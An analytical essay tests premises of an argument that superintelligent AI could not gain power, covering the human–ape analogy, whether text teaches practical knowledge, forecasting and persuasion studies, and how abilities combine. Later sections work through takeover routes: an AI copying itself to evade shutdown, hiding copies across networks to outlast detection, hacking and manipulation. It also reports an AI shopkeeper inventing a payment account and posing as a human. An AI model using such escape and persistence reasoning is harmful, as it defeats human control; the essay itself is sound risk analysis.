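Apes could not use human culture by reading people's plans, copying their weapons or hiring some people to protect them from others. People facing an AI would have laws, armies, laboratories and other AI systems. They also decide how to train an AI and when to release it, while apes had no say in how people evolved. In the Oxford Martin School's description of Bostrom's book, this chance to make the first move is humanity's one advantage.

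Some differences favour the AI. Early humans had to build up their culture almost from nothing, but an AI starts with much of what people have written down, and it would not have to repeat the long wait between the first modern brains and the first factories. Copies of an AI can also share what they learn, and Russell expects every program and robot running a general-purpose AI to have access to all human knowledge and skills. A project that now needs many specialists could then do without them and much of the time they spend explaining things to one another.

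Henrich's example of the explorers is therefore only limited reassurance about AI. The explorers died because they lacked local knowledge, which suggests that an AI with only ordinary intelligence could be formidable if it had enough of that knowledge. It would still be competing with people who also have the knowledge and already control the physical resources.

The Neanderthals may be a closer parallel than gorillas, since they had culture of their own. Their brains were about as large as ours, and they made tools, used fire and hunted big animals. Despite this culture, they died out about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe, though they left some of their genes in us. Researchers still disagree about whether they died out because of smaller numbers, a changing climate or some difference in ability, so their extinction isn't good evidence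 that the more intelligent species prevails.

### How far the analogy goes

Humans show that one kind of mind can have vastly more power than another, even when their brains are made of the same materials and a few million years of evolution separate them. Any argument that such gaps are impossible must be wrong. Premise 8 is a poor general rule about species, because a modest difference in brains eventually led to an enormous difference in power.

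The human case alone can't establish how often a large lead in intelligence gives one group power over another, and we can't assume that it always does. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice, but they don't control what happens to mice. Humans' advantage seems to have depended on particular abilities, especially learning from others and adding to what they learned, and it took most of our species' history to produce anything like today's power.

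It is also hard to say what it would mean for an AI to be as far above people as people are above apes. Russell himself says that AI abilities vary too much from task to task for a single scale of intelligence to apply. We would have to ask whether people could copy or counter particular abilities in time. For example, an AI that finds software flaws a hundred times faster than any engineer could break into many computers. But people, unlike gorillas, may be able to use the more capable system to defend themselves. If the owners of those computers can run the same AI first and repair the flaws it finds, much of its advantage disappears.

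## Can human text teach an AI how the world works in practice?

Premise 7 of the case against superintelligence is that much of the knowledge behind practical success comes only from acting in a particular place, and that an AI can't get enough of it from human text. The economist Friedrich Hayek described this kind of knowledge in 1945, giving as one example a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Textbooks don't contain that information, and it is useless once the ships have left. If power depends on thousands of such facts, an AI that had read everything ever published could still be as badly prepared as Franklin's crew was in the Arctic.

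### The octopus on the cable

Some linguists make a stronger claim, that text alone can't even teach a machine what words mean. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue for it roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is its link to something outside language, namely what speakers use it to communicate.
2. A language model that learns only by predicting text sees expressions and nothing else.
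3. Expressions alone don't contain enough information to work out what they are linked to.

Conclusion: such a model can't learn meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to sound right. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus says "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear and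 can't help.

When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current language models give sensible advice, but that doesn't refute the argument, because people have written a great deal about bears. Bender and Koller argue that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many answers. But a learner can also pick up rules for combining what it knows, just as a child who can add doesn't need to memorise every sum. The octopus is also at an unusual disadvantage because it overhears only two people, while a language model is trained on text by millions, including engineers who explain catapults and sailors who explain rope.

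Premise 3 is therefore the doubtful one. You can draw a map of a country's towns from a table of the distances between them, but you can't tell which way is north or whether you have drawn a mirror image. Once someone shows you the true positions of three towns that aren't in a line, you can place all the others. Text may work in a similar way. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a simple linear transformation can closely align the internal representations of networks that learned separately from text and from images. Researchers usually find such a transformation using words and pictures they already know to match, which is like being shown the three towns. So text seems to supply much of the structure, and a little contact with the world might supply the rest.

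Even then, the machine might not be able to act on what it knows. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), another reply to the octopus test, accepts that text is enough for structural knowledge, but says that acting in the world also takes motor skills and a way to connect them to words. This distinction between knowing and acting is more useful for a question about power than a definition of meaning, since A may not care whether the octopus understands the word "bear" as long as its advice works.

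### What a child sees

Yann LeCun argues from quantity. In early 2024 he compared a four-year-old child with a large language model of the time. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. LeCun assumed that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres in total and that each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second:

58 million × 2 million × 10 = about 10^15 bytes

LeCun assumed that the model had been trained on 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. The child had therefore taken in about 50 times as much data. In later talks he assumed only 1 byte a second per fibre and a model with more training text, which puts the child and the model both at about 10^14 bytes. The comparison evidently depends a lot on rough guesses.

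A bigger problem is that bytes measure the size of a signal, not how much anyone can learn from it. An hour of video of a parked car takes up gigabytes but reveals little more than one photograph. The sentence "This car's brakes failed last week" takes about 35 bytes and states a fact nobody could learn by looking at the car. LeCun replies that repetition in what we see is useful, because a learner can practise by predicting one part of a scene from another. That is true, but it doesn't make every byte equally valuable. Children who are born blind take in far less data by LeCun's count, yet they learn to talk and reason. They still touch things, listen and move around, so their case is evidence against his byte-counting argument, but it doesn't show that people can learn without experience.

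LeCun is probably right that writers leave a lot out. For example, they rarely explain how far a full cup can tilt before it spills, because readers already know.

### Looking for a world inside a network

Researchers can check what a network has learned by looking at its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. A common tool is the linear probe. Suppose a model represents each city by only two numbers. A researcher finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best matches the latitudes of some cities, then tests it on others. Suppose the best formula is 20 times the first number plus 5 times the second. If the numbers for Oslo are 2.6 and 1.6, the formula gives 60 degrees, which is correct. If it also works for the other test cities, the activations contain information about latitude.

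In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used this method on Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. Their probes recovered the approximate locations of places around the world and the years when historical figures died. The models had learned from text, without being given an explicit map or timeline.

Kenneth Li and colleagues went a step further with Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's pieces. They trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Probes could identify which pieces were on which squares from the network's activations. A probe alone can't show whether a network uses the information it contains, so Li and colleagues also altered the activations to change the colour of a piece. The network's predictions generally changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using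 some internal record of the position.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead test whether a model applies its knowledge to new tasks. They retrain a model on small sets of examples in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world, such as the position on an Othello board. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer. If the model gives different answers, it is probably relying on something other than the board.

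In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then retrained it to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. When they searched for a formula to fit the network's answers, they got a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was a cosine of a cosine and didn't include distance. The same procedure found Newton's law every time when they applied it to a simple learner that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

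The Othello results were more mixed. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues retrained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. It had apparently learned little more about the position than its original task required. Yet this knowledge carried over to some new tasks. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves could then learn to judge which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same design without that training.

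In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure with planets to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin a random code, so the network had to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added some noise in training so the network would learn to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions the network was given.

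| Past positions visible | Fit of a probe for force | Fit of a probe for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network had a long record of past positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. It could not do this with only two positions, and its activations then contained an almost exact value for the force.

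So a network of this type can represent Newtonian forces, but the researchers had to know some physics to choose the right setting. The network that fitted ellipses also predicted the orbits more accurately, so ordinary training didn't push it toward Newtonian forces. Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier by giving every sun the same mass. They relied on linear probes, which don't show whether the network would use the force in a new task.

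These experiments are a fair warning about learning the causes of events from records of them, but language models can read Newton's law in a textbook instead of discovering it from orbits. The warning applies more to things nobody has explained in writing, such as why one company's customers keep leaving. Even reading the explanation isn't always enough. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 a planet's coordinates and a few values of the force, without saying what the values were. The models had surely read about gravity, but most of their predictions for the missing values were poor.

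### A shop in an office

A shop is a better test of practical knowledge than a board game. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers through the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model as a shopkeeper.

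The table sorts some of the failures by whether the program lacked knowledge of its surroundings.

| Failure | Did it lack local knowledge? |
|---|---|
| It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. | Perhaps at first, but it kept the price after a customer told it about the fridge. |
| It sold metal cubes for less than they cost. | No. It quoted prices without doing any research. |
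| It did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. | No. The customer had told it what he would pay. |
| It gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were staff. | No. It agreed that this was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. |
| It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. | Possibly, but it made up an account instead of checking or asking. |

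The program also claimed for a while to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand. Anthropic could not fully explain this episode. It blamed many of the other failures on inadequate tools, poor memory and Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to agree to discounts. The customers were also unusually difficult, since Anthropic's staff enjoyed trying to trick Claude. But an AI that sought power would also meet people who wanted to trick it, so it matters that the staff succeeded so easily.

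That December, Anthropic described a second phase in another report called *Project Vend* (2025). According to The Decoder, the shop had become profitable with newer models, better software and more bureaucracy. For example, the program now had to look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. These changes mostly made it use information that was already available. Because Anthropic changed the model and the software together, we can't say how much each contributed.

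People could still manipulate the program, and it still made legal mistakes. When an employee suggested a contract to buy onions months later at a price fixed in advance, the program was ready to go ahead until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. The program made this mistake because it failed to check the law, which is in the written record, and not because it lacked experience in the onion business.

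In Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment, staff gave Claude agents instructions, and the agents then bought and sold goods for them without human intervention. An AI can gain a lot of local knowledge this way, by asking the people who have it.

### Freelance work

One small shop is not much evidence, and a company that sells the model ran the experiment. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects that people had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Each agent got the client's instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

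AI systems have improved a great deal since that score was recorded. The reasons for the failures are more useful than the number. Agents delivered damaged files, left out parts of the job or produced work that looked amateurish. The clients had written down the local facts, such as the dimensions of a building, so a lack of those facts can't explain most of the failures. Some agents may have lacked another kind of practical knowledge, such as an animator's sense of when a movement looks wrong. People develop such knowledge by making something, looking at the result and trying again, and written instructions convey it badly.

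Neither test shows how an AI would perform when people hide what they know. A customer will say what drink she wants and a client will explain the job, but a politician will not tell a rival which of his allies are about to desert him.

### Learning by acting

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, agree that human data isn't enough. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI is using up the best human data, and that this data can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They write that a system that had learned only from the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People got past such ideas by running experiments and seeing what happened, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems must do the same.

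Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously over months or years, act on the world through computers and instruments, and judge success by results. At present, an expert often rates an AI's answer before anyone has tried it. For a cake recipe, they would instead ask people whether they enjoyed the cake. Agents could then discover good recipes that experts wrongly dislike, which they can't do when they learn from the experts' ratings. Their main example of success is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by practising with software that checks proofs.

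Both sides of the debate about superintelligence can cite this paper. Supporters of the situated view can point out that two leading AI researchers consider a record of human thought insufficient and want agents to learn from their surroundings. Opponents can reply that an AI can have surroundings too, so the limits of text apply to only one way of training it. I. J. Good's self-improving machine would have to run experiments, but nothing in the paper implies that it would stop at the human level, and Silver and Sutton expect such agents to go far beyond that level.

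Developers have moved some way in this direction. Current models learn from images and video as well as writing, according to a Physics World report of a talk by Silver. They also use reinforcement learning to learn from the results of practising with tools. Premise 2 of the octopus argument is therefore no longer true of them. Bender and Koller said that a model might learn meaning from text combined with other data. In another of their thought experiments, a model reads a huge amount of Java code but never sees a program run, so it has no way to learn what the code does. Today's coding agents run their programs and see the output.

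A shop gives much slower feedback than code. Suppose it has 100 visitors a day, 20% of them buy a certain snack, and the owner wants to know whether a higher price would cut this to 18%. She needs about 3,100 visitors at each price to distinguish that drop from chance with reasonable confidence, so the test takes two months. A more intelligent owner would face the same limit, as does an investor judging a fund by its past returns.

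An AI that ran 1,000 such shops could collect the data in less than a day, but it would learn only the average effect of the price across all the shops. If customers in one town care much more about price than customers elsewhere, the AI would have to spend two months on that shop to find out, like any other owner. Sharing experience between copies is therefore a large advantage only where places are alike. The need for local evidence is the strongest part of premise 7, because no amount of text or experience from other towns can completely replace it.

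However, much unpublished local knowledge is already in digital form. A company's emails, invoices and chat messages record who is behind schedule, which customers are unhappy and which ships are half empty. No manager has time to read them all, but an AI could, and it might then know more about the company's current situation than anyone who works there. It would still miss whatever people say only in person. Companies give AI systems this kind of access because it makes the systems more useful, so how much local knowledge an AI has will depend partly on what people choose to show it.

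## Would an AI need to be better at everything to gain power?

Premise 9 is that an AI would need to be better than people at everything to gain power over them. The earlier premises give reasons to expect gaps in an AI's abilities, such as clumsy hands or poor local knowledge, but a gap keeps an AI from power only if gaining power depends on the missing ability. The argument therefore needs a further premise about how abilities combine. Chollet's comparison with a factory, where one slow machine holds up the whole line, comes closest to supplying one.

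### Weakest links and best shots

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) studied how individual contributions combine into something a whole community shares. Economists had usually assumed that the community gets the sum of the contributions. Under his weakest-link rule, it gets only the smallest, as when each family maintains one stretch of a dyke and the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Under his best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and only one has to find it. Cornes (2007) treats these rules as the two ends of a range.

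The same rules can describe how the abilities of one AI or organisation combine. Suppose an AI rates 10 at research and software but 2 at physical work, and a rival organisation rates 6 at all three. In the last column, the AI pays people to do the physical work at level 6.

| What decides the contest | AI alone | Organisation | AI with hired workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest ability | 2 | 6 | 6 |
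| All three multiplied | 200 | 216 | 600 |
| All three added | 22 | 18 | 26 |
| Strongest ability | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Without hired workers, the AI loses the contest decided by the weakest ability and wins the one decided by the strongest. With them, it ties in the weakest-ability contest and wins the other three. If it could hire people at level 7, it would win all four, but its rating would drop back to 2 if they quit.

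Even a contest decided by each side's weakest ability doesn't require a lead in everything. An AI rated 7 at all three abilities would beat a rival rated 10, 10 and 6, although the rival is better at two of them. An AI needs to lead in every ability only if its opponents can choose which one decides the contest. People might be able to do this with an AI that runs in a single building, because they could cut off its electricity however good it was at research and software. They would lose this option if the AI could use its software skills first, for example to copy itself elsewhere.

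### The abilities that bring power

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom names six abilities that would matter most to an AI seeking power. The table adds the main places where an AI would use each one.

| Ability | What Bostrom thinks it could bring | Where an AI would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | More of the other abilities | Computers |
| Strategy | Distant goals, even against clever opponents | Politics, business and war |
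| Social manipulation | Human supporters, or release from confinement | Conversations |
| Hacking | Computing power, money and control of infrastructure | Computers |
| Technology research | Weapons and surveillance | Computers and laboratories |
| Economic productivity | Money for influence, services and hardware | Markets |

These abilities span only a few environments, so most of the others where an AI might fail don't matter for gaining power. But those few are varied. Feedback comes much faster in hacking than in politics, so if the situated view is right, an AI should become good at hacking long before it becomes good at politics.

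Bostrom thinks an AI that was good enough at improving itself could acquire the other five abilities. That would make the contest closer to best-shot, because one outstanding ability would eventually be enough. Acquiring abilities this way is plausible for hacking but much less certain for politics, where the AI would still need experience that more thinking can't replace. His list is also a judgement about what brings power, not the result of a study, and it covers only abilities, whereas a president's power comes largely from holding an office whose orders people accept.

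### A forecast about persuasion

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. Both abilities are on or close to Bostrom's list. They think computers can far outperform people, as they do in chess, at relatively few real-world tasks. They argued that chance causes much of the error in forecasting and persuasion, and that trained people already come close to the best possible result.

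*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion in nearly 19,000 online conversations. In three of its four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters researched the topics in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

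| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

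These results weaken the reasoning behind the forecast but don't refute it. If trained people were close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, an AI couldn't have shifted opinions about 50% further than elite debaters did. But nobody in the experiments acted against their own interest in any serious way. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and giving away part of £1 requires very little. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier study, in which people could give up £20 for charity. They also predicted that teams of people with simple tools would do especially well, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues tested individuals and stopped them from pasting in prepared text.

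The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was the AI's effect on donations. An AI that needed lasting support would probably have to keep talking to people, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

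However, an AI might not need to persuade anyone against their interest, because it could pay people to help. So even if the forecast is correct, it rules out only some of the ways persuasion brings power.

### A forecast about forecasting

The evidence on forecasting has changed quickly. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested leading models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and found that they were still significantly worse than superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records of prediction. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had matched superforecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal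 Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The Cup is closer to the forecast's terms than the persuasion experiments are, since its questions are about real events whose outcomes are not yet known. But not all of its questions were geopolitical. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* mentions one on the price of oil and another on a hantavirus outbreak.

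A single Cup also has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. If half of the twenty best entrants were AIs and all twenty were equally good, an AI would win half of all Cups. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI from the company Preseen came third in the spring Cup but was 40th partway through the summer one. Scott Alexander judged then that the best people and the best AIs were too close to tell apart.

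The claim of parity on ForecastBench has critics. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as an estimate of the probability. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices its testers had shown it. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter. But Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the median superforecaster, had reliably beaten the market price. People and AIs may have scored alike on these questions partly because both stayed close to the market price.

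So far, AI has matched the best human forecasters without clearly passing them, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Alexander considers their prediction a good test case and expects a decisive answer within two years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%, but the lead he has in mind is modest. For an event that will happen and that a market of skilled forecasters puts at 50%, he estimates from analogies with chess and earlier advances that the best possible AI would say 54 to 62%. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that AI will become only slightly better than people, because many of the events we care about are chaotic.

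AI also does worse on questions about what would happen if someone took a certain action, which are the questions that matter most to a strategist. About a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the models of the time were significantly worse at these conditional questions. According to the article, experts at the institute still think AI trails the best people at them.

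Before these results came out, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their forecast in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They wrote that the limit on human forecasting moves as data and training improve, and that AI can improve both. They expect expert teams with fairly simple computer tools to reach almost all the accuracy that is possible. Their clarification is reasonable, but it makes the forecast harder to check. If the human team may use the latest AI, the AI is unlikely to beat it by much, and we would learn little from a tie about what people contribute. Their *At a glance*, a list of their main essays up to August 2026, has no title about either test.

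### Speed and copies

An AI could also gain an advantage by thinking faster than people, or by running as many copies, without thinking any better. The persuasion experiments are unusually clear evidence of this. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

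The unlimited AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the limited one made about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims changed opinions more. Inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. The AI's lead therefore seems to have come mostly from how much it could write, though it might have other advantages in a longer or more complicated negotiation.

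Speed helps with forecasting too. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI can do the full analysis.

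A small advantage in accuracy becomes valuable when an AI can use it many times. Suppose a forecaster wins 54% of bets that pay even money. After 100 independent bets of equal size, the forecaster has about a 76% chance of being ahead. After 10,000, a profit is practically certain. A fast AI that trades in hundreds of markets can make that many bets, so this accuracy would make it rich. It would not make the AI a reliable military strategist, because a government deciding whether to start a war gets to decide only once.

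Copies work in much the same way. The median canvasser in the persuasion study had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. Ten thousand copies of an AI could hold that many at once, and would finish in about 14 minutes if each conversation were as long as the study's policy conversations. But the participants had agreed to take part and were paid. Outside a study, most people won't spend 14 minutes discussing politics with a stranger, and websites can block accounts they can't verify.

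### Rivals who also have AI

People will use AI too, so comparing an AI with people who have none exaggerates its advantage. In the invented contest at the start, the organisation did all its own research and programming. If it buys access to a similar AI, its ratings might rise from 6, 6 and 6 to 9, 9 and 6. The AI with hired workers would still lead when the three abilities multiply, but by 600 to 486 instead of 600 to 216. The two would still tie in a weakest-link contest, and the AI would lead by only 10 to 9 in a best-shot contest.

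Rivals have already started to catch up in forecasting. Preseen's founders turned $35 into almost $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. When Alexander asked whether this could be repeated, one of the developers said no, because their AI had taken most of the easy money and people with similar AIs were competing for the rest. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are among the quickest to buy such systems and the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government.

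But institutions may be slow to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue. They point out in their essay that factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan again says that the effects of AI will take decades. Slow adoption is reassuring if AI can gain power only through the institutions that adopt it, but if an AI can act without waiting for them, slow adoption leaves defenders using older tools against it. For example, a bank that needs three years to approve a new security system goes without its protection during that time.

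Equal access wouldn't make everyone equally powerful either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company whose AI argues for both sides of a dispute can decide which positions the AI will refuse to defend. Much of the power could then go to the developers.

Whether people cooperate on defence may also depend on which of Hirshleifer's rules applies. He argued that communities come closer to providing enough of a shared good under the weakest-link rule, where one person's neglect can spoil everyone's work. He thought this explained why people behave unselfishly in disasters. Under the best-shot rule, each person is more tempted to leave the effort to others. Defence against a dangerous AI would involve both rules. Every company on a shared network would have to secure its own computers, but only one laboratory would have to discover a reliable way to detect the AI, so the others might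 wait for it to do so. People might cooperate against the AI as they do in disasters, but only once they agreed that there was a threat.

### At home in computer networks

Of the environments on Bostrom's list, computer networks suit current AI best. A model can act on them by writing text, and it usually finds out at once whether a command worked. In 2026 models completed simulated attacks in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Such cases show that an AI can reach places its developers did not intend, without having a body or being better than people at everything.

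An AI that can break into an organisation's computers may not be able to stay there undetected. Breaking in is close to a best-shot problem, because one weak point is enough. If an organisation has 500 computers and each independently has a 1% chance of a flaw the AI can use, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Staying inside is closer to a weakest-link problem, because the AI has to avoid every mistake that would reveal it. If the defenders have a 2% chance of finding it each day, its chance of lasting 90 days is about 16% (0.98^90).

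The AI could improve its odds of surviving by copying itself. If it hid a copy in each of 100 networks and the searches were independent, about 16 copies would probably survive the 90 days, and at least one almost certainly would. But the searches wouldn't be independent if the copies all behaved alike. Once one organisation had found a copy, it could tell the others what to look for, and they could disconnect the affected machines and restore their backups.

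Some weaknesses are also common to nearly every network. Banks, governments and phone companies rely on a few encryption methods, so an AI that broke one of them could get into many places at once. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in late 2026 American government agencies and companies including Amazon, Apple and Google called for a rapid switch to new methods after advances in breaking codes. He connects this to the unexpected abilities AI may gain, but says the situation was not yet clear. The response shows that defenders can act together, though a switch protects everyone only when the slowest organisations have made it.

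An intruder can do damage well before it has lasting power, because shutting down a hospital's computers is much easier than running the hospital. To do more with its access than cause damage or collect ransom, an AI would need a steady income, equipment that keeps working and people who go on cooperating for years.
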